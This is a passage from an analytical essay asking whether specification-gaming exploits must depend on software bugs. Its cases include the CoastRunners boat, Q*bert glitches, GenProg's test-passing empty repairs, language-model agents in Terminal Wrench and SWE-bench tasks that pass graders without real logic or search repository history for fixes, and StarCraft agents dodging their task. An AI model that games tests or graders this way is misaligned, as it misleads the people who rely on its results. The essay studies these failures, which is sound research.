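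ChildOfCv called this "just theory" and had not yet watched the memory during a glitched round. But it fits the earlier player's recollection that Coily was always present, and it explains why a small difference in timing could matter. It would also make the fault a simple coding mistake, since nobody would plan for a snake's position to reset a timer. A snake in row 7 is a good example of what Dullien calls a weird state, because it has no meaning in a game with six rows. Even if the theory is wrong, the game still departs from its manual, which describes a new pyramid appearing when the player completes the old one.

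The theory would be easy to test in an emulator that displays memory. During a glitched round, the timer's byte should keep returning to a value that matches Coily's horizontal position. If it does, a programmer could block the write that causes this without changing the rest of the game. Chrabaszcz's code page includes a program for running the policy that found the glitch, so the same policy could play the repaired game. Its average score would replace the estimate of at most 9,200 points.

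## Exploits that need no faulty code

Both *Q\*bert* solutions, the endless round and the trick of luring the snake over the edge, probably depended on faults in the game. The looping boat from OpenAI's 2016 experiment apparently did not, and it is the basis of the main objection to the strong reading of the bug test:

1. The looping boat is an exploit.
2. Every part of the game ran as written.
3. Therefore an exploit need not depend on a bug.

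Faulty code also runs as written, so the second premise must mean that the code did what its programmers planned. Anyone who thinks that a solution is an exploit only if it depends on a bug must reject one of the two premises.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI trained the agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, using Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

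The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. Its average score was still about 20% higher than that of human players.

This can happen without any error, as in this invented example. Suppose the course takes two minutes and has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that hits them all scores 300. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every ten seconds, circling earns 360 points in the same two minutes. A finishing bonus of more than 60 points would make racing the better choice. If each run lasted four minutes, circling would earn 720 points, and the bonus would have to be more than 420.

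Whether the first premise is true depends on what the task was. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score has no reason to mind a loophole. The boat did well by that standard. But OpenAI wanted to measure racing performance, and its researchers called the reward misspecified, so the boat's behaviour was an exploit of the task they had in mind.

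On the second premise, OpenAI mentions no bug and attributes the result to the layout of the targets. This is weaker evidence than a code audit would be, but the strategy needs only features that any player can see, since boats can turn and targets reappear.

Two later accounts of *CoastRunners* differ from OpenAI's. Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game and group it with games in the Arcade Learning Environment. OpenAI's post does not mention Atari, and the mistake could lead readers to attribute the boat's behavior to a bug in an old game, like the one in *Q\*bert*. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. The game's makers had written that score for people who would race anyway, and the researchers assumed it would also work for an agent. Nobody could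 have found that assumption by reading the code, because no program contained it.

Something similar happened in a 2021 competition for agents that play *NetHack*, a dungeon game whose goal is to retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

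### Falling creatures and a radio

Some of the creatures in Karl Sims's experiments exploited a bug and others did not, which allows a closer comparison. To evolve movement on land, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motions, but Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and that some somersaulted to travel further.

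A real tower would do the same. When a rigid pole of height *L* tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by *L*/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of *L*/20, so a 10-metre pole would average half a metre per second without any muscle power, and a pole twice as tall would score twice as much. The energy comes from the creature's starting position, which the experiment supplied without requiring the creature to do any work.

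In the same project, Sims also used speed to score his twitching swimmers, which gained energy from integration errors. A more accurate integration method would have removed most of the swimmers' advantage but hardly changed the falling creatures' scores, so the swimmers had a high bug dependence and the falling creatures had almost none. Sims wanted neither behavior, and he stopped the falling without changing the physics, by giving each creature time to collapse before he began measuring its speed.

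Peter Krcah later bred jumping creatures on a different simulation platform and also had to change his score. He first measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but also some tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far a creature's initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures improved their scores almost tenfold by growing into long poles with a heavy head and toppling over, which swung the foot into the air. Both scores rewarded creatures that did not jump, and this required no error in the physics or the arithmetic.

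Bird and Layzell (2002) evolved circuits on physical hardware, so a hidden simulator fault cannot explain their result. According to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, after removing the capacitors that engineers normally use to set its frequency. Circuits scored points for producing any signal at all, for matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping it steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio. It picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, and these stayed stable enough during the measurement, which lasted two thousandths of a second, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

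The physics was real, so it could not have been faulty. The scoring also worked as planned, since the researchers had deliberately rewarded even noise to give evolution somewhere to start. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses the boat and a radio-like circuit as examples of what can go wrong when a system optimises a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal.

### Rewards that an agent can earn twice

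Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues used another such proxy in their benchmark based on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which each agent controls one unit of an army. They rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, measured by lost hit points or shield points. But units of one race, the Protoss, recover their shields over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units, let their shields recover, and then damaged them again.

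Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. A team that destroys it immediately earns 150. A team that drains the shield five times, waiting for it to recover in between, and then destroys the enemy earns 5 × 50 + 100 = 350.

Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In a potential-based reward, the designer gives every situation *s* a number *Φ*(*s*), and a step from *s* to *s′* earns, leaving aside any discount for later rewards,

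*Φ*(*s′*) − *Φ*(*s*)

These rewards add up to zero over any sequence of steps that returns to its starting situation. In the example, *Φ* could be minus the enemy's remaining hit points and shield points. The agent would then earn 50 points for draining the shield and lose 50 when it recovered, so destroying the unit would be worth 150 however long the fight lasted. The boat's score had the same gap as the damage reward, because hitting a target earned points and no points were subtracted when the target returned.

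The code for the two damage rewards might differ by a single line that determines whether an increase in the enemy's health counts against the team. The agents exploited a coding error if the designers meant to count every change in health and forgot the increases, but the code was correct if they meant to reward damage, which is how Dharna and colleagues describe it. In both cases the agents would behave the same way and the designers would presumably object.

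### Broken graders and incomplete graders

In programming tasks, the score usually comes from a *grader*, a program that runs tests on the submitted code. A grader can be broken, so that it doesn't check what its author planned, or it can work as planned but be incomplete because the plan left out necessary checks.

GenProg, a system from 2009, evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes some of its stranger results. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contains no items that could be out of order. The tests checked order correctly, but a complete specification would also require the output to contain the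 same items as the input.

In another case, a web server had a security hole in the feature that lets visitors send it data. The server had five tests, none of which used the feature normally, and GenProg removed the feature. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

The deleted answer file is harder to classify. Some tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted answers, and one candidate deleted the file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues explain that, because of the way the test function was written, the missing file gave every candidate in the population a perfect score. If the programmer meant to pass a program only when its output matched the trusted answers, passing one when there were no answers was a coding error. But the programmer may have meant only to count differences and never considered that the file could be missing.

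A fourth result did require a fault. GenProg's test program and the one for the PHP language interpreted the number that reports how a process ended differently, so a crash counted as a pass. GenProg learned to make PHP crash every time. This can happen, for instance, if one part of the number records a crash but a program reads only the part for ordinary errors, which is zero. Each program might be correct by its own convention. Weimer asked whose "fault" or "responsibility" such a failure would be at a company.

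He suggests that test writers ask whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass the test. This finds weak tests without anyone having to decide whether they are broken or incomplete.

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) later found that for 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs gave correct outputs even on the existing tests. They had been accepted because of errors in the programs that ran the tests. For the other 18 defects, at least one repair passed the tests properly, but only 2 of the defects had a correct repair. About 70% of the 53 failures therefore came from faulty testing programs, and 30% from tests that were too weak. Of the 110 repairs that properly passed the tests, 104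 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality.

Even this division involves some judgement. Some of the faulty tests checked only whether a program exited with the success code. That is an error if the test was meant to compare outputs, but an incomplete test if it was meant to check the exit code.

GenProg's creators accept that tests are always partial, but argue that a repair can be acceptable even if it removes something. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), they describe a repair to the directory server OpenLDAP that removed a faulty loop and, as a side effect, limited the numbers that identify types of request to 127. The server uses only 30 such numbers, so in practice it behaved as it would have with the developers' own repair. A repair is therefore not an exploit merely because it deletes code or passes an incomplete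 test.

### Programs with no real logic

Graders for language models have similar weaknesses. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials they had 395 suspect tasks, and further trials with three models confirmed that 331 were exploitable. Their dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits. In 2,243 of these, the model's program passed the tests but had no real logic. In 849, the solution followed the letter of the specification but violated its intent.

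The prompt asked for exploits, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat without encouragement. This does not weaken the objection to the strong reading, which holds as long as some exploits don't rely on bugs.

The overlap between categories is a bigger problem. The labels add up to 6,447, an average of almost 1.8 per exploit, and a program with no real logic may also have passed by tampering with the system. The four categories for replacing system programs, altering shared files, manipulating timers or scores, and reading the grader or its answers have 1,515 labels in total. Even if each label belonged to a different program with no real logic, 728 such programs would have none of these labels.

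For those 728 programs, the most likely explanation is that the tests checked too little. But the labels do not record whether a grader worked as its author intended, so some of the programs may have relied on a coding error in the grader.

An agent can get an undeserved pass without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task had asked for, and the tests passed, but it put them in a new file when the grading instructions required an existing one. The study treats this as a problem with the task or its grader, not as reward hacking. If the people who set the task reject the solution, it is still an exploit in the bug test's sense, because it scored well without doing what they wanted.

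### Answers left in a repository

Many programming tasks come from the history of real software projects. The task's builder copies a project's repository, which stores past versions of its code, and resets it to a date before the developers fixed a certain problem. The agent then has to fix that problem. But resetting a repository does not delete later versions, so the developers' fix may still be there.

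It is hard to say whether this is a bug. The version-control software works as intended. If the builder wrote a script to remove the later versions and it didn't, the script has a coding error. If the builder never considered those versions, the environment lacks a constraint, which is a bug only in the wide sense.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three runs per task. Gui had removed the later versions and blocked internet access, so every recorded attempt to look up the answer failed. All the models except Claude Opus 4.8 made such attempts, and Gui considered that model's only flagged behaviour ordinary engineering.

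Gui considers it honest to look through a repository's full history routinely, even if this reveals a later version, but considers it cheating to search for the later fix. Gui treats recovering material that the history no longer lists as more serious, and searching outside the repository as the most serious.

The bug test could not distinguish an agent that comes across a fix left in the repository's history while browsing from one that searches for it. If both agents copy the fix, their solutions depend equally on the leftover history, since cleaning the repository would remove the answer for both. The agents differ in what they were trying to do.

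Cleaning can remove the benefit of such searches without stopping them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) removed later versions from its training tasks, but agents still searched the history in 21% of runs. Those runs passed slightly less often than runs overall (56.6% against 60.0%). Runs in which the agent retrieved existing solutions passed more often, at 72.3%.

The team therefore added a filter for badly matched tasks and tests, and a monitor of the agent's actions. Across three versions of the SWE-bench programming benchmark, the share of tasks that agents solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The monitor can flag an agent for looking up the answer even if no code is faulty.

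### Calling a bad reward a bug

A defender of the strong reading can reply that the boat did depend on a bug in the design of the score. Many engineers use "bug" this broadly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) includes in its list of common bugs in graders for language models a mathematics grader that accepts the first number anywhere in the answer. It also lists a code grader that runs only the tests the model can see, although such a grader may work exactly as its author planned.

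Counting design bugs, like using the wide sense of "bug", makes the strong reading true by definition, so it no longer helps anyone find exploits. The strong reading is a definite claim if "bug" means only faulty code, but then it is false, because the boat, the falling creatures and the empty list are all exploits that needed no faulty code.

The broad sense also makes the weak reading less plausible. A boat that hits targets on its way to the finish gets its points from the same badly designed score, so if depending on a design bug were enough to make a solution an exploit, honest racing would be an exploit too. Subtracting the benefit the bug gives to ordinary play would not help much, because deciding what counts as ordinary play is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

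A possible compromise is to call a design faulty only if it breaks a requirement written down beforehand. If OpenAI had written that the boat must finish the race, a reviewer might have found the flaw before training by working out that the lagoon was worth more points than the course. This version of the test is not circular, but it is unnecessary for the boat, since anyone who has the requirement can check whether the boat finished. Looking for a bug is more useful with Sims's swimmers, because it is easier to find an energy leak in a simulator than to judge how fast a strange creature ought to swim.

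Ray's method starts from a requirement of this kind. Every sample answer has a label for whether the grader should accept it, and the errors that matter most are those in which the grader accepts an answer labeled "incorrect". An existing open-source grader, math-verify, accepted all ten samples that contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with the study's stricter rule. That seems fairer than calling it a bug, because another user might accept those answers.

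The Qwen Team goes further, calling reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of continued optimisation towards an imperfect objective. This is plausible for reward hacking in general, but the team's own results show that developers can patch individual loopholes, even if a stronger agent later finds others.

### The test as a sufficient sign

The defender can also give up the strong reading and say that the test was only meant as a sufficient sign of an exploit. The boat is an exploit that the test fails to detect, but it does not refute this weak reading, because a sufficient sign need not appear in every exploit.

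Accepting this reply means that finding no bug is only weak evidence that a solution is genuine. Of the 55 repairs reported for GenProg, 53 (96%) were wrong. An evaluator who looked only for faulty code would have set aside the 37 that came from errors in the testing programs. That would have removed most of the wrong repairs, but 16 of the remaining 18 (89%) would still have been wrong. GenProg is an extreme example, and better tests would give a lower figure.

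### A failure of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues attributed their sliding robot's behavior to a failure of abstraction, meaning that the task was built on a wrong assumption. Such failures can also explain exploits that need no faulty code. Designers usually make these assumptions unconsciously, because the detail never occurs to them.

This explanation treats the reward and the environment as parts of one task specification, so a physics error and a badly chosen score are both ways of getting the specification wrong. It fits a wide range of cases:

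| Case | What the designer assumed | Did the code depart from its plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Looping boat | More points mean more progress in the race | Apparently not |
| Falling creatures | A creature gains speed by moving its body | No |
| Shield regeneration | More damage brings victory closer | Apparently not |
| Empty list | A sorting program returns the items it received | No |
| Deleted answer files | A candidate program leaves the answers alone | Disputable |
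| Twitching swimmers | Errors in the simulated motion stay small | Depends on the plan |
| Feldt's landing aircraft | The computer can store every force that occurs | Almost certainly |

The deleted answer files also fit a more specific failure that Krakovna and colleagues call *reward tampering*. Every task specification exists somewhere physically, such as in a file, so an agent may be able to change it, though designers commonly assume that it cannot.

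The explanation unifies the cases, but accepting it means giving up the bug test as a way of identifying exploits, because every case in the table involves a mistaken assumption, whether or not the code was faulty. A mistaken assumption doesn't always indicate an exploit, either. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled in an interview that Go players learn to play a shoulder hit, the type of move that Move 37 was, only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The move overturned an assumption about how to play well, but it helped AlphaGo win under the rules of Go, which was the task. To distinguish this kind of assumption from the one in the boat case, we have to know what the designer wanted from the task.

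The idea is more useful before training, when designers can list their assumptions and check them. They can check some, such as the largest force a simulator can store, by reading code, but others concern how people or agents will behave. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that might use a security hole in the routing software or nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. A programmer could close the security hole, but the nudging might involve no faulty code to repair.

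## Who decides what counts as a bug, and whether it may be used

People usually decide whether something is a bug separately from whether anyone may use it. They can agree that a program is faulty and still disagree about whether a researcher, a player or a gambler may benefit from the fault. On the weak reading of the bug test, any solution that depends on a bug is an exploit, so deciding that something is a bug also decides that nobody may use it.

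Deciding whether something is a bug also takes different knowledge from deciding whether it may be used. A programmer is well placed to judge whether her code does what she intended. But whether a solution may use a bug depends on the purpose of the task, and she may not have helped set that task.

### The disagreement over *Q\*bert*

Chrabaszcz and colleagues at first called only the endless round a bug, and they thought the agent lost a life each time it jumped to lure Coily off the pyramid. Atari Compendium lists both the endless round and the jump as bugs, and says the agent loses no life by jumping.

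This disagreement was about what the game does, not what "bug" means, and it ended when the researchers corrected their account. Players were the better authority here, because anyone can watch the number of lives on the screen. One player wrote in mckafka99's thread that after a similar jump "your death won't count against you".

Players know less about what the programmer intended. Atari Compendium marks ten oddities in the game as bugs, and seven of them affect only the picture or the sound, such as a tune that plays after only some games. It does not mark the trick of jumping straight through Coily, although a player who masters the timing becomes very hard to kill. Another player in the thread said that passing enemies in mid-air gave him infinite points. The contributors may see jumping through Coily as a skill, but that doesn't show that the programmer wanted it.

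Warren Davis, who designed the arcade original but did not know the Atari version's code, said the endless round "certainly doesn't look right", as Knight reports in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*. He doubted that the arcade version would do the same. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* overstates his remarks by presenting them as confirmation that the agent had found something unintended.

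His opinion still carries some weight because he knows the original game, which the port (a version adapted for another machine) partly imitates. But the Atari version also departs from the arcade game on purpose. Pixelated Arcade lists 1,000 points for finishing the first round of the arcade game, the Atari manual lists 3,100, and nobody calls the difference a bug. A difference from the original shows a fault only if the port's makers meant to copy that feature.

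Dave Hampton programmed the Atari 2600 version, according to Pixelated Arcade. He would know best what its code was supposed to do, but neither Silicon UK nor Knight quotes him. Even he might not have planned for a player who keeps moving after the round is over, and he could then say only what he would have wanted. The maintainer of an emulator can say whether it behaves like the console, which helps to locate a fault but does not show that the game has one.

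The researchers knew little about the game's code, but they had the most authority over whether the solution was acceptable because they had set the task. They called the endless round a bug and still counted its points in their table of results and statistical comparison. This makes the endless round a serious candidate for a counterexample to the weak reading.

The researchers remarked that their agents sometimes pursued reward "even at the cost of the main game objective", so they distinguished between scoring points and playing the game well. They accepted a solution that depended on a bug if the task was to get points, and reported an exploit along with their other results if the task was to play *Q\*bert*.

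### Naming a fault after its repair

The *StarCraft II* benchmark with the regenerating shields shows how a label can depend on what researchers do after they find a problem. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which the rewards kept rising and the agents seemed to be learning to win small battles. When the researchers watched, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the trained policies controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at fighting, took over outside that area.

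The researchers changed the boundary so the built-in player could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues therefore list the case under weaknesses in the environment. They add that if the researchers had penalised the agents for the handover, the same behaviour would have counted as hacking the reward function.

An invented example shows how small the difference between the two repairs may be. Suppose a win is worth one point, the built-in player wins 90% of its battles, and the agents win 40% when they fight for themselves. Running away then earns 0.9 points on average, and fighting earns 0.4.

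| Repair | Average score for running away | Bug dependence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | | |
| Units outside the area stand idle and lose | 0 | 0.9 | Environment weakness |
| Leaving the area costs one point | −0.1 | 1.0 | Reward hacking |

After either repair, fighting is the better choice. The old policy's bug dependence is nearly the same in both cases, but the label changes.

Dharna and colleagues use similar reasoning for the hide-and-seek players who carried a wall across an endless plain. The hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the plain and added a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues class the case as an environment problem because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward, but they say it could easily have been classed as a reward problem. Classifying by repair gives no clear answer when a case has two different kinds of repair.

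Classifying a solution by how the problem was fixed makes the bug test hard to use. Nobody could apply the test to a new solution until someone had made the fix, and two teams could classify identical behaviour in opposite ways because one of them found it easier to add a penalty.

Dharna and colleagues, however, do not use the categories to decide which solutions are legitimate. Engineers can use the labels to decide whether to revise the reward or change the environment. The troubleshooting table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is more detailed, with separate rows for faults in what the agent observes, how the environment carries out the agent's actions and how a run ends, each with its own check.

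This defence is strongest when only one kind of repair would work. In Feldt's aircraft simulator, somebody had to repair the force calculation. A heavier penalty for force would have changed nothing, because the program would have calculated the penalty from a force it had recorded as zero. In the *StarCraft* case, an engineer could have fixed the problem starting from either label.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the reward. For the *StarCraft* agents, one such measure would be the share of each battle during which the trained policies were in control. A fall in that share would have exposed the problem without anyone having to decide whether the boundary was faulty.

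### Bug reports that were not about bugs

Programmers often disagree about which problems count as bugs. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 reports that five open-source Java projects had accepted and marked as fixed in their tracking systems.

Herzig read every report and categorized it according to written rules. The 3,093 reports whose original label Herzig thought was wrong then went to Just, who classified them without seeing Herzig's new labels. They disagreed on 340 of these, or about 11%, and settled them together. The work took about 725 hours. Nobody checked the reports whose original label Herzig thought was correct, so the study may have missed some wrong labels.

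About a third of the reports filed as bugs turned out to be something else:

| Category after the review | Share of reports filed as bugs |
|---|---|
| Bug | 66.2% |
| Improvement to an existing function | 9.0% |
| Documentation | 5.1% |
| New feature | 3.9% |
| Reorganisation of code | 2.8% |
| Other | 13.0% |

Mistakes in the other direction were rare, with only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests really being about bugs. The wrong labels matter because researchers use bug reports to work out which files are most prone to error. On average across the five projects, 39% of the files that seemed to have had a bug never had one.

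Herzig and colleagues suspect that the main cause is a difference in perspective. Users tend to call any problem a bug, and the person who files a report chooses its category. Many tracking systems select "bug" by default, and developers rarely correct the label after solving the problem. Herzig and colleagues add that developers also disagree with one another about what a bug is.

Their own rules classify many reports by how they were fixed, much as Dharna and colleagues do. One user of the Tomcat web server complained that the program ignored a setting. The program and its documentation spelled the setting differently, and the developers decided that the documentation was wrong. They corrected the spelling there, so the report became a documentation issue.

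Another rule counts a request to bring an existing feature into line with its specification as an *improvement*, although the mismatch would be a clear example of a bug under the definition used for the bug test. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would have changed their results. The figure of 33.8% therefore measures how often the people who filed reports disagreed with one set of rules, not how often they were wrong about a settled fact.

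The same percentage may not apply to AI research, where people who report an error in simulated physics have often examined the code. But a researcher whose agent does something strange in a game she did not write is in much the same position as Tomcat's user. She knows that the program did not do what she expected, but she doesn't yet know whether the program or her expectation is wrong.

### When researchers have reason to accept a bug

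*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it, overwriting whatever is stored next to that space. The agent might use this to give itself a very high reward. The paper argues that, from the agent's point of view, "this is not a bug, but simply how ...", so using it is as valid as any other way of getting reward.

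This is better read as a prediction than as a defence of using bugs. Training rewards whatever raises the score, and the score includes no penalty for using the overflow. The paper also suggests ways of preventing such strategies, including formal verification of parts of the system and limits on the maximum reward. Another suggestion is *trip wires*, weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and monitor so that they can stop an agent that exploits one. Designers would have no reason to plant trip wires if they thought it acceptable for an agent to use any available bug.

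The argument also applies to exploits that don't involve bugs. In the paper's next example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes. This strategy requires no faulty code, and it is just as valid from the agent's point of view.

A better reason for accepting some bugs comes from Krakovna and colleagues' argument for tolerating loopholes in general. When researchers use Atari games only to compare learning algorithms, it is "unimportant in this context" whether the agent used a loophole, and a new loophole is even a good sign. A loophole becomes a problem when somebody wants the task itself done, such as having a robot stack blocks.

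Even a researcher who cares only about algorithms has some reason to worry about rare glitches, though. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and each has a 10% chance per training run of finding a glitch worth a million points. With three runs each, an algorithm has a 27% chance of finding the glitch at least once. The chance that exactly one of the two finds it is

2 × 0.271 × 0.729 ≈ 0.40

In about 40% of such comparisons, one of two equally good algorithms would appear far better than the other. More runs would help, and so would reporting scores with and without the glitch. Researchers could do both without calling the glitch illegitimate.

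Another reason to welcome these solutions, according to Lehman and colleagues, is that exploits reveal hidden faults in simulators and hardware that would otherwise remain a danger. An energy leak that lets one creature fly may also be distorting the results for creatures that seem to walk normally. But researchers who value an exploit for this reason are treating it as a bug report. They still repair the simulator and discard the creature, as the weak reading would recommend.

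### Rules for players

Competitive gamers have had to write rules about glitches. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* records the highest human scores on the original console. Its rules forbid "exploiting glitches or scoring anomalies" and refer players to the site's catalogue for the current list. Both *Q\*bert* solutions are in that catalogue, so neither would be allowed.

The rules do allow *point-pressing*, collecting points repeatedly instead of progressing through the game. In *Infiltrate*, the record with heavy point-pressing is 2,043,600, set by a player who sat in the lower-left corner and kept firing. The scoreboard also lists a record without it, 100,250. A person who circled in a lagoon to hit the same targets, as OpenAI's boat did, would probably be allowed to keep the score.

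The scoreboard's rule is close to the bug test in both its readings, since it excludes tricks that need a glitch and allows repetitive scoring that doesn't. People can therefore run a competition on that basis. The rule suits the scoreboard because the players who use it have agreed to treat high scores as the goal. It would have been a poor rule for OpenAI, which wanted to measure how well an agent could race.

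The agent doesn't lose a life when it makes the luring jump, so the jump counts as a glitch under the scoreboard's rule. If the agent had lost a life with each jump and won it back with the points, as the researchers first thought, it would have been point-pressing.

An alternative to disqualifying a score is to exclude what a bug contributed to it. According to a note on the record for *Congo Bongo*, the score leaves out the extra lives from a glitch that occurs when the score counter rolls over. This resembles subtracting a policy's bug dependence from its score.

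These rules also make it difficult to compare people and agents. The scoreboard's record for *Q\*bert* is 2,400,000 points, more than twice what the agent earned in its glitched games. The record holder had to play without either trick and on an original console, because the rules forbid emulators. The agent played in an emulator, used the glitch and had to stop at a time limit. To say which plays better, a researcher has to choose one set of rules for both.

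Another competition, in 1997, ended differently. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues report that one evolved player learned to choose squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. A program that crashed forfeited the match, so the evolved player won many games.

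These wins depended on a fault, since an opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have kept playing. But the fault was in the opponents' programs, not in the rules or the contest software, and people who play competitive games generally expect to profit from an opponent's mistakes. The instructor might still have objected if he wanted the contest to measure skill at tick-tack-toe. Under the bug test, the evolved player's strategy would count as an exploit regardless of whose bug it was.

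### A casino and a cash machine

Courts have dealt with the same problem in cases where the reward was money. The defendants in *United States v. Kane*, John Kane and Andre Nestor, had won hundreds of thousands of dollars from video poker machines by pressing the available buttons in an unusual order. Nobody accused them of tampering with the machines.

The Laboratorium's *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013) describes Kane's method. He played one kind of poker at a low stake until he had a large win, $820 in one case. He switched to another kind and played until a win made the machine offer a double-or-nothing bet. Then he put in more money, raised the stake to the maximum and went back to the first game. The old win was still on the screen, and when he cashed out, the machine paid it again at the new stake. With the stake raised from $1 to $10, the $820 became $8,200.

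There was little doubt that this was a bug. Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013) attributes it to a series of programming errors, and the manufacturer issued a patch once it understood the problem. The dispute was over whether the players committed a crime by using it.

Prosecutors relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that punishes people who commit fraud by using a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. The government argued that the defendants had permission to play poker but not to produce payouts the casino never intended. The defendants replied that the software set the limits of their permission.

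In October 2012, a magistrate judge recommended dismissing these charges. He reasoned that a human dealer enforces the rules at a card table, while in video poker "the software acts as the gatekeeper". He also relied on a recent appeal decision, *United States v. Nosal*, which held that the law does not cover misusing information that a person is allowed to access. Separately, he found that a poker machine with no connection to the outside world was not the kind of computer the law protects.

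The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside* (2012) objects to the gatekeeper argument because, if software authorises everything it fails to prevent, nobody can exceed their authorisation and the law would never apply. The post mentions an earlier case, *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeal court held that using a command contrary to its "intended function" was unauthorised. It still tentatively agrees with the magistrate's conclusion, because the law requires both fraud and improper access, and the government treated the fraud itself as the improper access.

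The objection to the gatekeeper argument is sound, and it also applies to the idea that an agent may do whatever its environment permits. But the case did not establish that the men were entitled to the money. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, their conduct sounds like theft or fraud under state law. The government withdrew the hacking charges in 2013 and dropped the remaining charges, for wire fraud, that November, so no trial decided the question.

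The Laboratorium compares Kane with Kennison, an Australian who had closed his bank account but kept his card, which he used to withdraw 200 Australian dollars from an offline cash machine. The bank had programmed its machines to pay up to that amount to anyone with a card and its PIN when they were offline. Kennison argued that the bank had therefore consented, but the High Court of Australia held that a machine "could not give the bank's consent".

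A lawyer who judged only by whether the machine had a bug would have predicted the wrong result in both cases. The man who used the cash machine was guilty of larceny even though it was working as its programmers had planned, and the men who used the faulty poker machine went free. The cases involved different laws in different countries, so they do not contradict each other.

The Laboratorium argues that the difference between a bug and a feature is "a social fact, not a technical one". On this view, whether Kane had permission depends on what a reasonable player would have understood from the machine and its setting, not on the casino's private wishes. The best argument against him is that ordinary poker does not let anyone raise the stake after winning the hand. But his kind of poker existed only on those machines, so one could ask why it should not work that way. Gambling is also a contest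 in which each side looks for an advantage. Casinos dislike card counting at blackjack, for example, but it is illegal only with the help of a device.

### Different verdicts on the same run

These authorities relied on different things, and they would probably disagree about a person or an agent that used *Q\*bert*'s endless round:

| Authority | Main basis | Probable verdict on the endless round |
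|---|---|---|
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | The purpose of the experiment, which was to compare scores | The points count |
| Atari Compendium's scoreboard | A written rule and a list that players help to maintain | The score is not allowed |
| The magistrate in *Kane* | The text of the law, and what the software permitted | No unauthorised access |
| The High Court of Australia | Whether the owner had really consented | Not allowed unless the owner agreed |
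| The Laboratorium | Custom, and what a reasonable player would understand | Probably not allowed |

Someone can agree that the game has a bug and still reach any of these verdicts. The same run can be a valid result in an experiment and be disqualified from a scoreboard, because different people set the two tasks.

Hampton's intentions help show whether the *Q\*bert* code is faulty, while those of Chrabaszcz and colleagues determine whether the endless round did what they asked for in their experiment. Even if Hampton had said that he hated the glitch, the researchers could still have counted its points.

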